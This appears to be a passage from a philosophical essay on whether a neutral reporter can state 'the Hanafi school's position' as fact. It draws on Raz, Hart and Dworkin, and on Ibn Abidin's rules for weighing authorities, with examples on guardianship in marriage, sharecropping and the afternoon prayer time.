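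McBride's account can explain what Raz's vegetarian friend learns at dinner, at least if the cook has disguised the meat. The friend learns that he can't both eat the dish and act on his intention to be a vegetarian. So he learns something about what he ought to do, but not that eating meat is wrong. The account also explains how the Catholic can use "ought" and mean it, since he can believe in consistency without believing in Rabbinical law.

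Permissions are harder, and the Hanafi ruling on guardians is a permission. The natural counterpart of McBride's formula is P(h → m), "you may make it the case that, if you intend to follow the Hanafi school (h), you marry without a guardian (m)." But a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, and a Shafi'i woman is permitted not to have that intention, so P(h → m) is true of her whatever the Hanafi manuals contain. Saying instead that a woman who intends to follow the Hanafi school and marries without a guardian is not being inconsistent does not distinguish a permission from silence, because this would also be true if the manuals had never mentioned guardians.

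The conditional also fits advice better than reports. A historian's readers want to know what Hanafi doctrine contains, and most don't intend to follow it, so a statement about how their intentions and actions should fit together is no use to them. Carpentier notes that Raz himself denied that detached statements are conditionals. Even if McBride is right about the Catholic, his formula depends on a norm-proposition, because O(i → p) holds only if Rabbinical law actually requires p.

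McBride concedes that finding out what Rabbinical law requires can involve difficult interpretation, which may involve moral judgement. He sees nothing controversial in this, since descriptive facts still play a large part in the answer. But the need for moral judgement matters more when a reporter claims to be neutral. A reporter who applies the Hanafi proviso about a suitable match has to decide whether a particular husband is suitable. He still speaks from the Hanafi jurists' point of view if he asks what they would count as suitable, but if he relies on his own idea of a good husband, the answer is partly his, even if he never says he accepts Hanafi law.

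Landay argues that the Catholic is neither fully committed nor fully detached, because he may think that one reading of a disputed law is the most justified and recommend it to his friend for that reason. But he could think a reading is accurate and still reject the law, just as a historian can be sure what a treaty meant and think it a bad treaty. He stops being detached if he prefers the reading because it leads to a kinder result.

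### What a neutral reporter does

At least three kinds of statement are called "descriptive" because the speaker does not endorse the ruling. A sociologist who says that Hanafis in a certain town accept marriages without a guardian is describing people, and she can support her claim with interviews. A historian who says that Hanafi doctrine counts such marriages as valid is stating a norm-proposition, which he must support from the school's books. Someone who tells a Hanafi woman "You may marry without your father" may be giving detached advice, applying the doctrine to her without vouching for it.

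A neutral reporter who answers "What does the Hanafi school hold?" is stating a norm-proposition. Interviews would not settle the question, because everyone in the town could be wrong about the doctrine or never have heard of the rule. Detached advice requires more than answering this question, because the adviser also needs to know that the woman follows the Hanafi school and that her circumstances meet the rule's conditions. The Catholic knew his friend well enough to answer him, but someone writing an encyclopedia entry knows nothing about its readers.

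The same words can both inform and advise, as they did when the Shafi'i father told his daughter what their school requires. A historian who tells the bride what Hanafi doctrine holds about her marriage may also be doing both. He can add that he is an atheist, which cancels any suggestion that he accepts Hanafi law but does not cancel the advice. Raz's Catholic, for example, was advising his friend even though they both knew that the Catholic was not Jewish. To avoid advising the bride, the historian would have to say that he is only reporting what the books contain and has not considered whether her marriage meets their conditions.

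## How the Hanafi school's position is established

A historian who wants to report only what the Hanafi books contain still has to choose among conflicting opinions, as Hanafi muftis do. Ibn Abidin, a Damascus jurist who died in 1836, set out rules for choosing in a 74-line poem, *'Uqud rasm al-mufti*, and explained the poem in a commentary. The publisher of ISAM's critical edition, *Sharh Uqūdi Rasm al-Mufti*, describes the commentary as the best-known and most comprehensive Hanafi work on how to issue fatwas.

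### What "the Hanafi school" could mean

At least five things could make "The Hanafi school holds p" true: Abu Hanifa taught p, the best-attested early books contain it, later jurists preferred it, Hanafi muftis teach it today, or a state has enacted it as Hanafi law. These often coincide, but when they don't, two careful reporters can give different answers because they mean different things by "the school".

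The Hanafi school's position is hard to establish from Abu Hanifa's own teaching, because his students sometimes reported contradictory opinions from him. *The Principles of Iftā and its Etiquettes*, an English handbook that combines the contemporary jurist Taqi ‘Uthmānī's principles with Ibn ‘Abidīn's commentary, explains that a student might have misheard "it is not permissible" as "it is permissible", or might not have known that Abu Hanifa had changed his mind. Hanafi jurists also base some fatwas on opinions that he rejected.

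Ibn Abidin saw that it was puzzling to call an opinion Hanafi if Abu Hanifa had given it up and his student Abu Yusuf had adopted it. Norman Calder quotes his answer in *İbn Abidin’in ‘Ukudü Resmi’l-Müfti” Adlı Risalesi*. Ibn Abidin reasoned that Abu Hanifa had told his students to adopt whichever of his opinions the evidence best supported, so a student who did this was applying one of Abu Hanifa's own principles.

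The students also swore that they had never held an opinion that Abu Hanifa had not put forward himself. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn support this with a story that goes back to his student Muhammad al-Shaybani. In it, Abu Hanifa argues his students out of their answer to a question and into his own, then back into theirs, then into a third, and finally tells them that his own was right. If he regularly taught like this, he had probably defended most of the opinions his students went on to adopt. But then we can't tell whether the school holds an opinion from the fact that he once defended it, since he argued for all three answers in the story.

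In *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law*, Hallaq (2001) argues that the four men regarded as founders of the Sunni schools did not play that role in their lifetimes, and that later generations created the image of them as founders. He dates the formation of the schools to the middle of the tenth century, almost two hundred years after Abu Hanifa's death. If he is right, "What did Abu Hanifa teach?" and "What does the Hanafi school hold?" are questions about different periods.

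What Hanafi muftis teach today is good evidence of the school's position. Khan, in *Leaving the Position of Abu Hanifa and How to Determine the Relied-Upon*, advises followers with modern questions to rely on the qualified scholars of their own time and place. But a Hanafi jurist's word does not settle what the school holds, because even an eminent jurist can be wrong about his own school. In a commentary on hadith, the fifteenth-century Hanafi jurist al-'Ayni wrote that only the Shafi'is let a pilgrim begin with an unspecified intention, such as "whatever Zayd intends", but 'Uthmani and Ibn 'Abidin cite Hanafi law books that allow it.

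A state code is also only evidence of the school's position. Khan recommends the *Majalla*, the Ottoman civil code, as a guide to Hanafi commercial law. Its drafters drew on Hanafi doctrine, but it had legal force because the Ottoman state enacted it. If a parliament amended such a code, its courts would enforce different rules, but the Hanafi school's position would stay the same.

That leaves the early books and the preferences of later jurists. Ibn Abidin uses both, and gives priority to the later jurists.

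### Three layers of doctrine

Ibn Abidin sorts Hanafi rulings by how they reached later generations. The authoritative transmission (zahir al-riwaya) comes from six books in which al-Shaybani set out the school's doctrine. Later jurists trusted these books because many reliable people had passed them on. Rare transmissions (nawadir) also go back to Abu Hanifa and his students, but through weaker chains. They include al-Shaybani's lesser collections and books by other students, such as Hasan ibn Ziyad's *Mujarrad*. Later cases (nawazil or waqi'at) are later jurists' answers to questions on which Abu Hanifa and his students had left no ruling. Abu'l-Layth al-Samarqandi (d. 986) made the first collection of them.

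A ruling's layer depends on who transmitted it and how well, so an atheist can investigate it as he would the transmission of any other old text. This can be difficult. One of the six books, *al-Siyar al-Kabir*, on war and treaties, survives only inside a commentary by the eleventh-century jurist al-Sarakhsi. The manuscripts do not show where al-Shaybani's words end and al-Sarakhsi's begin, so modern editors have had to guess. In a passage on women riding horses, they attributed to al-Shaybani a hadith that specialists consider fabricated. Husain Kadodia, whose lectures supply many of the notes in ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn's handbook, found that an earlier jurist had quoted the same passage without the hadith, and concluded that the hadith belonged to al-Sarakhsi's commentary.

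Jurists have also disagreed about which books belong to the authoritative transmission. Uthmani and Ibn Abidin name six jurists who excluded *al-Siyar al-Kabir*, although most include it. In practice, Hanafis have often relied on al-Hakim al-Shahid's tenth-century abridgement of the six books and on al-Sarakhsi's commentary on it, both of which Ibn Abidin recommends.

### Ibn Abidin's procedure

In *Some Protocols of Fatwa in Light of Classical Scholarship*, Brooks translates the couplet that contains Ibn Abidin's main rule. A mufti must follow the authoritative transmission unless qualified jurists have preferred another opinion, in which case the mufti must follow that opinion. Combined with the rules that Ibn Abidin adds later in the poem, this gives the following procedure.

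1. Look for a preference (tarjih) by qualified jurists and follow it, whoever first held the opinion.
2. If there is no such preference, follow the authoritative transmission. If al-Shaybani's books differ, follow the one he wrote last.
3. If that does not settle the question, follow Abu Hanifa. If he has no known opinion, follow Abu Yusuf, then al-Shaybani, then Zufar or Hasan ibn Ziyad, who were also his students.
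4. If none of them ruled on the question, follow the majority of the leading jurists of later generations, such as al-Tahawi and Abu'l-Layth al-Samarqandi.
5. If they did not settle it either, work out an answer within the school, with great care and in fear of God.

A preference by qualified jurists overrides everything below it on the list. Zufar ranks low among Abu Hanifa's students, but later jurists preferred his opinion on some rulings. Ibn Abidin counts seventeen of these in the poem and twenty in a larger work. He also gives rules for particular subjects: Abu Hanifa's opinion prevails on worship, Abu Yusuf's on judging and al-Shaybani's on inheritance. Calder notes that such rules sometimes conflict with the general ranking, and treats them as exceptions to it.

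Abu Hanifa's students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani sometimes agreed with each other against him. Some earlier authorities let any mufti choose between the two opinions in such cases. Ibn Abidin allowed the choice only to a mufti who could weigh the evidence himself, and he thought there were none left in his day. Everyone else has to follow Abu Hanifa, unless qualified jurists have preferred the students' opinion.

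Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified, and Hanafi writers rank their jurists partly to settle this. Below Abu Hanifa, they place jurists who derived rulings by his methods, then those who ruled on questions he had not addressed, those who worked out the implications of existing rulings, and those who could compare opinions and say which was stronger. All of these may state preferences, but lower-ranked jurists may only pass on what others preferred. The ranking is open to dispute, and two nineteenth-century scholars, al-Marjani and al-Lucknawi, found mistakes in the version by the Ottoman jurist Ibn Kamal. Khan adds that ability comes in degrees, so a scholar may be qualified in one area of law and not in another.

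Khan gives three grounds on which qualified jurists have departed from Abu Hanifa: stronger evidence, pressing need and changed custom. A mufti who isn't qualified to assess those grounds needs to recognise when a jurist prefers one opinion over another. An explicit preference, such as "this is sound" or the more emphatic "the fatwa is on this," overrides one that the jurist only implies by the order in which he presents the opinions. To recognise an implied preference, the reader has to know the jurist's habits. Qadi Khan, a twelfth-century jurist, puts the opinion he prefers first, while al-Marghinani puts the argument for his preferred opinion last. A reader of Hamilton's English translation of al-Marghinani who didn't know this could understand every sentence and still report the wrong opinion as the school's.

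Hanafi jurists also rank the school's books. Short manuals, known as the basic texts, come above commentaries, which come above collections of fatwas, unless a jurist has explicitly marked the opinion in the lower-ranking book as better. Uthmani and Ibn Abidin list six basic texts, from al-Quduri's eleventh-century *Mukhtasar* to al-Halabi's sixteenth-century *Multaqa al-abhur*. Ibn Abidin's list, as Calder gives it, also includes a short manual by al-Marghinani.

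‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn also explain why some books are unsafe to use for a fatwa. The author may be unknown or disputed. He may have mixed weak opinions with strong ones, or compressed his material so much that readers misunderstand it. Good copies may be unavailable. The book may also be about something other than law, like the hadith commentary in which al-‘Ayni misreported the Hanafi position. Ibn ‘Abidīn warned muftis not to rely solely on even a book as important as *al-Durr al-mukhtar*, on which he wrote his largest commentary.

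A book can also become reliable again. Jurists used to warn against *al-Muhit al-Burhani* because copies were scarce. ‘Uthmānī's nephew has since compared the surviving manuscripts and published the book in twenty-five volumes, and the handbook now ranks it among the most important reliable texts. So an editor with no authority to prefer one ruling to another can still affect which rulings muftis may cite.

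### Sharecropping and the unsuitable husband

In a sharecropping contract (muzara'a), a farmer works someone else's land in return for part of the harvest. By the usual account, Abu Hanifa held such contracts void, but his students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani held them valid. Later jurists followed the students' opinion in their fatwas because people needed the practice.

If this account is correct, Ibn Abidin's procedure gives the answer "valid" at the first step. Without the jurists' preference for the students' opinion, a mufti who couldn't weigh the evidence would have to say "void", because he must follow Abu Hanifa even when both students disagree with him. "Abu Hanifa held sharecropping void" and "The Hanafi school holds it valid" can therefore both be true. To check the account, a reporter would need to find a qualified jurist writing something like "the fatwa is on their opinion" in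 a book that muftis may rely on. Finding the students' opinion in an early book would not be enough.

Marriage without a guardian is more complicated because establishing the school's position requires choosing between transmissions. If the husband is not a suitable match, Hafeez's account implies that the marriage is valid until a judge annuls it, whereas al-Kawthari, giving the relied-upon position, holds that it is not valid at all.

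The usual explanation is that the two positions come from different layers. According to the authoritative transmission, a marriage to an unsuitable husband is valid but open to annulment. According to a rare transmission from Abu Hanifa through Hasan ibn Ziyad, it is void from the start, and later jurists preferred this ruling for fatwa. Ibn Abidin's procedure gives priority to their preference, even though the other ruling is better attested. Asking what Abu Hanifa taught would not settle the school's position, since both rulings are attributed to him. If this explanation is right, a historian who used only al-Shaybani's six books would describe early Hanafi doctrine correctly but get the relied-upon position wrong.

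The difference could determine whether a bride inherits from an unsuitable husband. If the marriage is valid until a judge annuls it, she can inherit if he dies before anyone goes to court, but she cannot if the marriage was void from the start. A reporter who tells her only that "the Hanafi school allows a woman to marry without a guardian" has not told her which of these is true. And if qualified jurists preferred different transmissions, the first step of the procedure would not give her an agreed answer.

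### A rule of recognition for a school

Ibn Abidin's procedure resembles Hart's rule of recognition. An English judge decides whether a statute is law by asking whether Parliament enacted it, and need not ask whether it is wise. Similarly, a mufti who follows Ibn Abidin asks whether qualified jurists preferred an opinion. Calder points out that Ibn Abidin never refers muftis to the Qur'an or the Prophet's example in the poem, and he quotes the thirteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Salah, who said that a mufti relates to his school's texts as its founder related to the texts of revelation.

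For Hart, whether a rule of recognition exists is a question of fact about what officials do and which departures they criticise. There is evidence that Hanafi jurists treat Ibn Abidin's main rule as a rule of recognition. Ibn Abidin reports a consensus that a mufti may not simply choose a weaker opinion. He makes exceptions for necessity and for a learned person acting on his own judgment, but holds that a judge's ruling has no effect if it rests on a weak opinion. *On reading two epistles of Muhammad Amin Ibn ‘Abidin of Damascus* explains that he was respecting the terms on which the Ottoman state appointed judges, which bound them to the school's established rules. Maliki jurists enforced a similar rule. Brooks quotes a report that one of them, al-Ghubrini, annulled a verdict because the judge had followed a very weak opinion.

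A historian can study all this without accepting any of it. A jurist who prefers an opinion is judging it to be better, but the historian only has to report that judgment. Members of parliament may vote for a bill because they think it just, and an opponent can still report accurately that it passed. Similarly, an atheist can establish that later jurists preferred the students' opinion on sharecropping without deciding whether they were right.

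The comparison is less exact for officials. A judge holds a post, and there is usually a record of the appointment. A jurist's standing to state preferences depends largely on what other jurists think of his learning, and they may disagree. Historians can also study reputation, but it is less clear-cut than a list of judges. A reporter may therefore be certain that a jurist stated a preference but less certain that it counts toward the school's position.

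Calder raises a different doubt, about what the procedure is for. He thinks that in practice a mufti would look first in the standard manuals and usually find his answer there. The jurists who wrote those manuals had needed rules for choosing among early opinions. For later jurists such as Ibn Abidin, the same rules mainly served to justify what the manuals already contained. If Calder is right, we can't treat Ibn Abidin's procedure as an independent check on the manuals. But this doesn't seriously weaken the claim that the school's position is a matter of fact. That claim requires jurists to accept the criteria, and they can do so even if they seldom use them to find an answer. Still, a practice is often messier than a participant's description of it, so Calder's doubt is a good reason to compare Ibn Abidin's rules with the fatwas Hanafi muftis actually gave.

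A report of the school's position also needs a date. On the usual account of sharecropping, at first no qualified jurist had preferred the students' opinion. By Ibn Abidin's criteria, the statement "The Hanafi school holds sharecropping void" would have been true then but would be false now. Statements about English law need dates for the same reason, though it is usually easier to tell when a statute changed than when a preference became established.

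How factual the question is also depends on who is asking it. A historian, or a mufti who can't weigh the evidence himself, has to find out what other people preferred, and can be right or wrong about it. A jurist qualified to state preferences may also have to decide which opinion deserves to prevail, and later muftis may cite his answer as the school's position. Ibn Abidin thought that muftis who could weigh the evidence no longer existed, but Khan considers independent reasoning within a school necessary in the modern world. If Khan is right, some of Hanafi jurists' current answers to "What does the Hanafi school hold?" are partly judgments about what it should hold.

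## When authorities within one school disagree

Hanafi jurists disagree about some questions that their books have covered from the start, such as when the afternoon prayer begins. Each of the five daily prayers has its own period, and a prayer said before its period does not count. Jurists define the start of the afternoon period by the length of a shadow, so the answer is a number. If a school's position is ever a plain matter of fact, it should be on a question like this.

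### One shadow or two

On Abu Hanifa's better-known view, the noon prayer's period ends and the afternoon prayer's begins when the shadow of an upright pole exceeds its noon length by twice the pole's height. His students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani put the change at one height. If a 1 m pole has a noon shadow of 0.3 m, the afternoon prayer begins when the shadow reaches 1.3 m according to the students and 2.3 m according to Abu Hanifa. The shadow takes an hour or slightly more to grow from one length to the other, and an afternoon prayer said during that time is on schedule by the students' rule but too early by Abu Hanifa's.

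Both sides argue from hadith. The students' side cites a report in which the angel Gabriel taught the Prophet the prayer times. Haddad explains in *Time of ‘Asr in the Hanafi Madhhab* that Abu Hanifa relied on a parable about hired labourers. The Jews work until noon, the Christians from noon until the afternoon prayer, and the Muslims from then until sunset for double the wage. The earlier workers complain that they did more work for less pay. Abu Hanifa inferred that the time from noon to the afternoon prayer must be longer than the time from then to sunset, and so favoured a late start. But the students' rule can meet this condition too. In the pole example, it would put the prayer about three hours and twenty minutes after noon at the equinox, leaving about two hours and forty minutes until sunset.

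Abu Hanifa himself may have held more than one view. The two-shadow view is the authoritative transmission, and al-Shaybani passed it on although he disagreed with it. *Asr Timings*, a fatwa by Cassim from Birmingham, quotes two Hanafi books that differ on what another student, Hasan ibn Ziyad, reported. In one, Abu Hanifa agrees with the one-shadow view. In the other, he holds that the time for the noon prayer ends at one shadow but the time for the afternoon prayer does not begin until two, which leaves a gap when neither can be said on time.

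In *al-Durr al-mukhtar*, al-Haskafi, writing in the seventeenth century, gives the one-shadow view as the one to use for fatwa. He calls it clearer because of the report about Gabriel, and he quotes an earlier book, *al-Fayd*, which says that fatwa follows the students' position and that people at the time followed it in practice.

Ibn Abidin objected to this in *Radd al-muhtar*, his commentary on al-Haskafi's book. Darul Uloom TT's *The Time Asr Salaah Enters*, an article in favour of the two-shadow view, translates the passage. Ibn Abidin points out that this view is the authoritative transmission, that several jurists had called it sound or preferred it, and that the basic texts adopt it. The early jurist al-Tahawi had written that he accepted the students' opinion, but Ibn Abidin denies that this makes it the school's position. The remark in *al-Fayd* covers both the afternoon and night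 prayers, and Ibn Abidin says it is correct only for the night prayer. He concedes that the report about Gabriel supports the students but says that Abu Hanifa's proofs are strong too.

Two modern muftis agree that the school's relied-upon position is two shadows but disagree about whether a Hanafi may act on the other opinion. In The Sunni Way's *Is the Asr Salah of a Hanafi valid in the Asr time*, one mufti acknowledges that *al-Durr al-mukhtar* prefers the students' view but rules that a prayer said after one shadow and before two does not count, and that a Hanafi must repeat it. The other, Cassim, calls two shadows the school's official fatwa, yet he permits his questioner to pray at one. A reporter who told a worshipper only that "the relied-upon position is two shadows" would be correct by both accounts, but the worshipper would not know whether to repeat a prayer she had said at one.

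Ibn Abidin passes on the advice to say the noon prayer before the shadow has grown by one height and the afternoon prayer after it has grown by two, so that both are on time by everybody's rule. This doesn't help when the local mosque holds the afternoon prayer between those two times. Haddad reports that his teachers in Syria and Pakistan would rather a Hanafi follow the students than miss the congregation. The Sunni Way quotes stricter advice from the Indian jurist Ahmad Rida: a Hanafi who can find even one other person to pray with later should stay away, and one who can't should join the congregation and then repeat the prayer once the shadow has grown by two heights.

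### Disagreeing about the tests

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of disagreement about law. *The Grounds of Law* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) works through Dworkin's example of a speed limit. If it is true that nobody may drive over 55 miles an hour in California, something makes it true, such as a provision in the state's official statute book. Dworkin calls this the statement's "grounds". Two lawyers might agree that such a provision would settle the matter but disagree about whether the book contains one, which Dworkin calls an empirical disagreement. Or they might agree about what the book contains but disagree about whether that settles what the law is. He calls this a theoretical disagreement, because it concerns the tests for law.

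Dworkin's best-known example of a theoretical disagreement is *Riggs v Palmer*, an 1889 New York case that *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (Leiter 2009) also discusses. Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. Nobody doubted that the will met the statute's requirements. By Dworkin's account, the dissent applied the statute's plain words, which would have let Elmer inherit. The majority held that the statute could not have a consequence that the legislators would have rejected if they had thought of it, so Elmer got nothing.

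Part of the dispute between al-Haskafi and Ibn Abidin is empirical. They disagree about whether the remark in *al-Fayd* is a reliable guide to fatwas on the afternoon prayer, which historians could investigate by collecting fatwas from the period. Historians could also check Ibn Abidin's claims about what the basic texts contain.

The disagreement about al-Tahawi is harder to classify. Nobody in the dispute denies that he accepted the students' view, and Ibn Abidin himself ranks him among the leading jurists. If al-Haskafi thought that an eminent jurist's acceptance was enough to establish the school's position, he and Ibn Abidin disagreed about the tests. But he may only have thought that the students had the better support overall. In that case, both men could have applied the same tests and reached different results.

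Khan allows a jurist to depart from Abu Hanifa when custom has changed, but only where no explicit text of the Qur'an or hadith has settled the matter. Both sides derive the prayer times from hadith, so a jurist who argued from the custom that *al-Fayd* describes would have to use a looser test than Khan's or argue that the hadith leave the point open.

Ibn Abidin's procedure seems to favour the two-shadow view. If conflicting preferences cancel out, the mufti falls back on the authoritative transmission, and in matters of worship Abu Hanifa's opinion normally prevails. The one-shadow view could prevail only if a preference for it were strong enough to override both rules. Al-Haskafi and Ibn Abidin can agree on this and still disagree about how to weigh a statement that "the fatwa is on this" against a long list of basic texts. The dispute is therefore mostly empirical, but a reporter who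 has checked every quotation may still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

Duarte d'Almeida argues that Dworkin's labels are misleading, because even his "empirical" questions depend on norms. A book can't be California's official statute book unless somebody has the legal power to make it official. "Qualified jurists preferred two shadows" also depends on norms, because the school's norms determine who is qualified.

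### Replies to Dworkin

Dworkin used theoretical disagreement to attack legal positivism, the view that what counts as law in a society ultimately depends on social facts. Hart's rule of recognition exists only where officials converge on its tests. The judges in *Riggs* disagreed about a test, so there would seem to have been no rule on that point for either side to be right about, although both wrote as though there were. Likewise, wherever Hanafi jurists' tests differ, there would be no answer for them to be right about or for anyone else to report as the school's.

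Leiter accepts this consequence. He thinks the only intelligible dispute about the tests is over a "head count" of what officials actually do. If they have no common practice on a point, people who argue about what the law already requires are either mistaken in thinking there is an answer or disingenuous, because they are trying, perhaps unconsciously, to change the law. Leiter (2016) later defends this position against Kevin Toh in *Theoretical Disagreements in Law* and maintains that it is compatible with a correct reading of Hart. He also doubts that the objection would be fatal even if positivists had no good answer, since physicists did not abandon the theory of gravity when they could not square it with the expansion of the universe.

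Al-Tahawi openly said which view he accepted, so he probably wasn't being disingenuous. Anyone who assumes that the school must have one correct answer to every question about prayer could more plausibly say he was mistaken. Counting authorities seems to give an answer here. Haddad sides with Abu Hanifa and says that Ibn al-Humam, Ibn Nujaym, al-'Ayni and Ali al-Qari do too. Even Rabbani, who does not say which view is stronger, reports in *The Hanafi `Asr Time* that most of the school's texts follow Abu Hanifa. An outsider could check that by counting, but someone would still have to decide which books to include and whether a basic text should count for more than a collection of fatwas.

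Duarte d'Almeida agrees with Dworkin that past decisions alone cannot make a statement of law true, but denies that Hart ever thought they could. He compares law to poetry. Poetry exists as a practice because people write and read poems, which are historical facts. It does not follow that such facts settle whether Yeats's "Sailing to Byzantium" is a lament about growing old. A critic who says it is claims that readers ought to understand the poem that way, and needs an argument about interpretation. Similarly, "The existence of law is a matter of fact" is an external statement about a practice. A judge who says what a statute requires makes an internal statement, which may rest partly on a view about how judges ought to read statutes. Dworkin's objection works only if positivists confuse the two kinds of statement, and Duarte d'Almeida thinks that many of them do.

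This defends Hart but makes it harder to claim that naming a school leaves only a question of fact. When Ibn Abidin denies that al-Tahawi's view is the school's position, he is making an internal statement and relying on norms about how a mufti should weigh authorities. A historian can report that Ibn Abidin argued this and that most later jurists agreed. If the historian weighs the authorities himself and decides which view is the school's, he is doing what Ibn Abidin did. Even if he does this well, as a detached outsider reasoning as a Hanafi would, he can no longer claim to have found the answer just by looking it up.

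*How to Answer Dworkin's Argument from Theoretical Disagreement* argues that positivists can reply without accusing anyone of confusion or bad faith, because officials need to converge only on general grounds of law and we should not take everything judges write too literally. This account seems to fit the Hanafi jurists better than Leiter's explanation. They accept the same general rules for choosing an opinion, even if they disagree about how to combine them when the evidence conflicts. That agreement is probably enough for a factual answer on sharecropping, but it doesn't guarantee one for every dispute.

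### Reporting that the school is divided

An outsider can report that the authorities disagree without weighing them. Rabbani, an insider, also reports the disagreement in his answer. He says that there is "great difference of opinion within the Hanafi school", traces it to the students' disagreement with Abu Hanifa, and adds that a Hanafi may follow either view when there is a need, such as a local congregation that prays at the earlier time. IslamQA's *What is the Hanafi Asr Time*, citing Ibn Abidin, calls two shadows the stronger opinion. A historian could cite both answers as evidence of a division without deciding whether that ranking is correct.

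But "divided" can mean that authorities of the school have held different opinions, which is true here beyond reasonable doubt, or that the school has no settled position, which Ibn Abidin would deny. The disagreement over sharecropping went back to the school's first generation, yet on the usual account later jurists settled it. If disagreement alone meant that a school had no settled position, the Hanafis would have one on few questions. So a reporter who calls the school divided, meaning that it has no settled answer, is taking a side on whether the question is settled, even though he hasn't chosen between one shadow length and two.

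He can avoid this by saying more, for example, "Abu Hanifa's better-attested view is two shadows, his two main students held one, most later authorities prefer two, and some prefer one." Readers can check every part of this, and a partisan of either view could accept it. It would help a historian or a Shafi'i scholar comparing the schools, but it would be less useful to someone who has to print one afternoon prayer time in a mosque's timetable. The Shafi'i school has its own dispute about congregational prayer, and anyone writing a test that accepts only one answer would have to choose between the views there too.

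### Naming a narrower authority

Asking about a specific jurist, such as Ibn Abidin, instead of "the Hanafi school" gives a more determinate answer, because one jurist's writings contain fewer conflicts than a thousand years of doctrine. Ibn Abidin argued that the afternoon prayer begins at two shadow lengths, and a reporter can say so without deciding whether al-Tahawi's acceptance of one shadow length counts against him.

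The narrower answer is less useful, however, to someone who asked about the Hanafi school. Al-Haskafi was also a Hanafi, and "Hanafi according to al-Haskafi" gives one shadow. If the reporter chooses Ibn Abidin, he needs a reason. He could say that Ibn Abidin is the better guide to the school's position. Many Hanafis would agree, and Khan credits Ibn Abidin with identifying the relied-upon position on most legal issues. But the reporter was trying to avoid judging who has authority within the school. He makes that judgment when he chooses whom to name, and the reader may not notice.

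Readers can disagree even about what a single author held. Faraz, in *Time for Asr*, warns that anyone who thinks Ibn Abidin preferred the students' view, or said that the fatwa is on it, needs to read him again. A reader could make this mistake by attributing to Ibn Abidin the opinion of al-Haskafi, whose text he was commenting on. A reader could also take Ibn Abidin's concession about Gabriel as support for the students, or his recommendation to pray after two shadows as mere caution.

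A reporter can be even more specific by naming the book and the passage and quoting the sentence. Hardly anyone with a copy of *Radd al-muhtar* will dispute that the sentence is in it. But the reporter then has to say what the sentence covers, and that may be disputed. The line from *al-Fayd* mentions the afternoon prayer, but Ibn Abidin says that it holds only for the night prayer.

We can therefore always narrow the authority further, but no level is guaranteed to end the disagreement. We can usually stop early, because people tend to agree about what a text says well before we reach a single sentence. Nobody in this dispute doubts, for example, that Abu Yusuf held the one-shadow view. But each step makes the answer less like the one requested. "This sentence appears in *Radd al-muhtar*" is about as factual as a report can be, but to get from there to "The Hanafi school holds two shadows",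 we would need to add that the sentence gives Ibn Abidin's considered view and that his view is the school's.

This last premise is not a problem for some people. If a woman has decided to follow Ibn Abidin whenever Hanafi authorities disagree, "Ibn Abidin says two shadows" answers her question. A court could have a similar rule listing the books its judges must use for Hanafi law. The narrower report is useful to these people because they, or someone with authority over them, have already chosen whom to follow. A reporter can't assume the same of everyone who asks about the Hanafi school.

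### Ibn al-Humam's dissents

A reporter also needs to know when an opinion belongs to the school. Hanafis have long accepted the opinions of Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani as the school's own, and the jurist al-Nablusi, who died in 1731, wrote a treatise whose title says that their doctrine is Abu Hanifa's. It is less clear whether the opinion of a jurist who lived seven centuries after the founders and disagreed with them belongs to the school.

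Ibn al-Humam (d. 1457) was a leading Hanafi in Egypt. He wrote *Fath al-qadir*, a commentary on al-Marghinani's manual, and *al-Tahrir*, a work on legal theory, the study of how jurists should derive rulings from the sources. He sided with Abu Hanifa on the afternoon prayer. But *Müteahhir Dönem Hanefî Fakihlerinin Kurucu İmamlara Usulde Muhalefeti Mümkün mü?* (Şahin, 2024) finds that he departed from the school's established views on several points of legal theory. Hanafis had generally held that nobody in the school departs from the founders on such points.

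These departures are a problem for the simplest account of what keeps a dissenter inside the school, which is that he still uses the founder's methods. If Ibn al-Humam changed some of those methods, he only partly meets this condition. Şahin answers that he disagreed on particular questions without giving up the school's method as a whole. He also reasoned from the evidence rather than borrowing another school's opinion. This description seems sensible, since few traditions would survive if members had to accept every principle. But it leaves open how many principles a jurist may reject before he is no longer working within the school.

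Jurists have also disagreed about his rank. According to Şahin, Ibn Nujaym counted him among those who may state preferences between existing opinions, while Ibn Abidin reported that many people said he could derive rulings himself. His student al-Sakhawi wrote that he would have become a fully independent mujtahid if long illnesses had not prevented it. The contemporary jurist Taqi Usmani calls him a mujtahid within the school. Şahin notes that, in Ibn Kamal's ranking, this would put him level with Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, which Şahin considers open to criticism on many grounds.

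Ibn Kamal's ranking is not a neutral way to settle this. He drew it up after Ibn al-Humam's death, in a treatise about whether an endowment for a donor's grandchildren covered girls. Şahin explains that Ibn Kamal wanted to show his own fatwa on the question was methodologically sound. The ranking may still be right, but a reporter who uses it to decide whether Ibn al-Humam's preferences count is relying on one Hanafi jurist's judgment about another.

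A Hanafi opinion is not necessarily the Hanafi position. The one-shadow view is a Hanafi opinion because two of the school's founding authorities held it and later Hanafi jurists defended it, but it is not the Hanafi position by Ibn Abidin's tests. If working largely within the school's method is enough to make an opinion Hanafi, Ibn al-Humam's departures on legal theory are Hanafi opinions too, but they could become the school's position only if other qualified jurists adopted them. Şahin warns that some of these apparent departures are preferences for an opinion already available, and that each has to be examined separately. A reporter who read only *al-Tahrir* might attribute Ibn al-Humam's own view to the Hanafi school, just as an English lawyer might mistake a judge's dissent for the court's decision.

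## Questions the school's books do not answer

The books of Ibn al-Humam and Ibn Abidin contain no ruling on whether people may pay with cryptocurrency, and neither do any of the older books that Hanafi jurists rank. But Hanafi muftis answer the question when Muslims ask it.

### Prediction, derivation and extension

Someone who says "The Hanafi school holds such payments invalid" may be predicting what Hanafi muftis would answer today. He may mean that the ruling follows from the school's recorded rulings and principles, or that it is the best way to extend the school to a new case, given what its rules are for. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, if most muftis misunderstood how the technology works, the prediction could be correct even though the ruling does not follow from the school's recorded rulings and principles.

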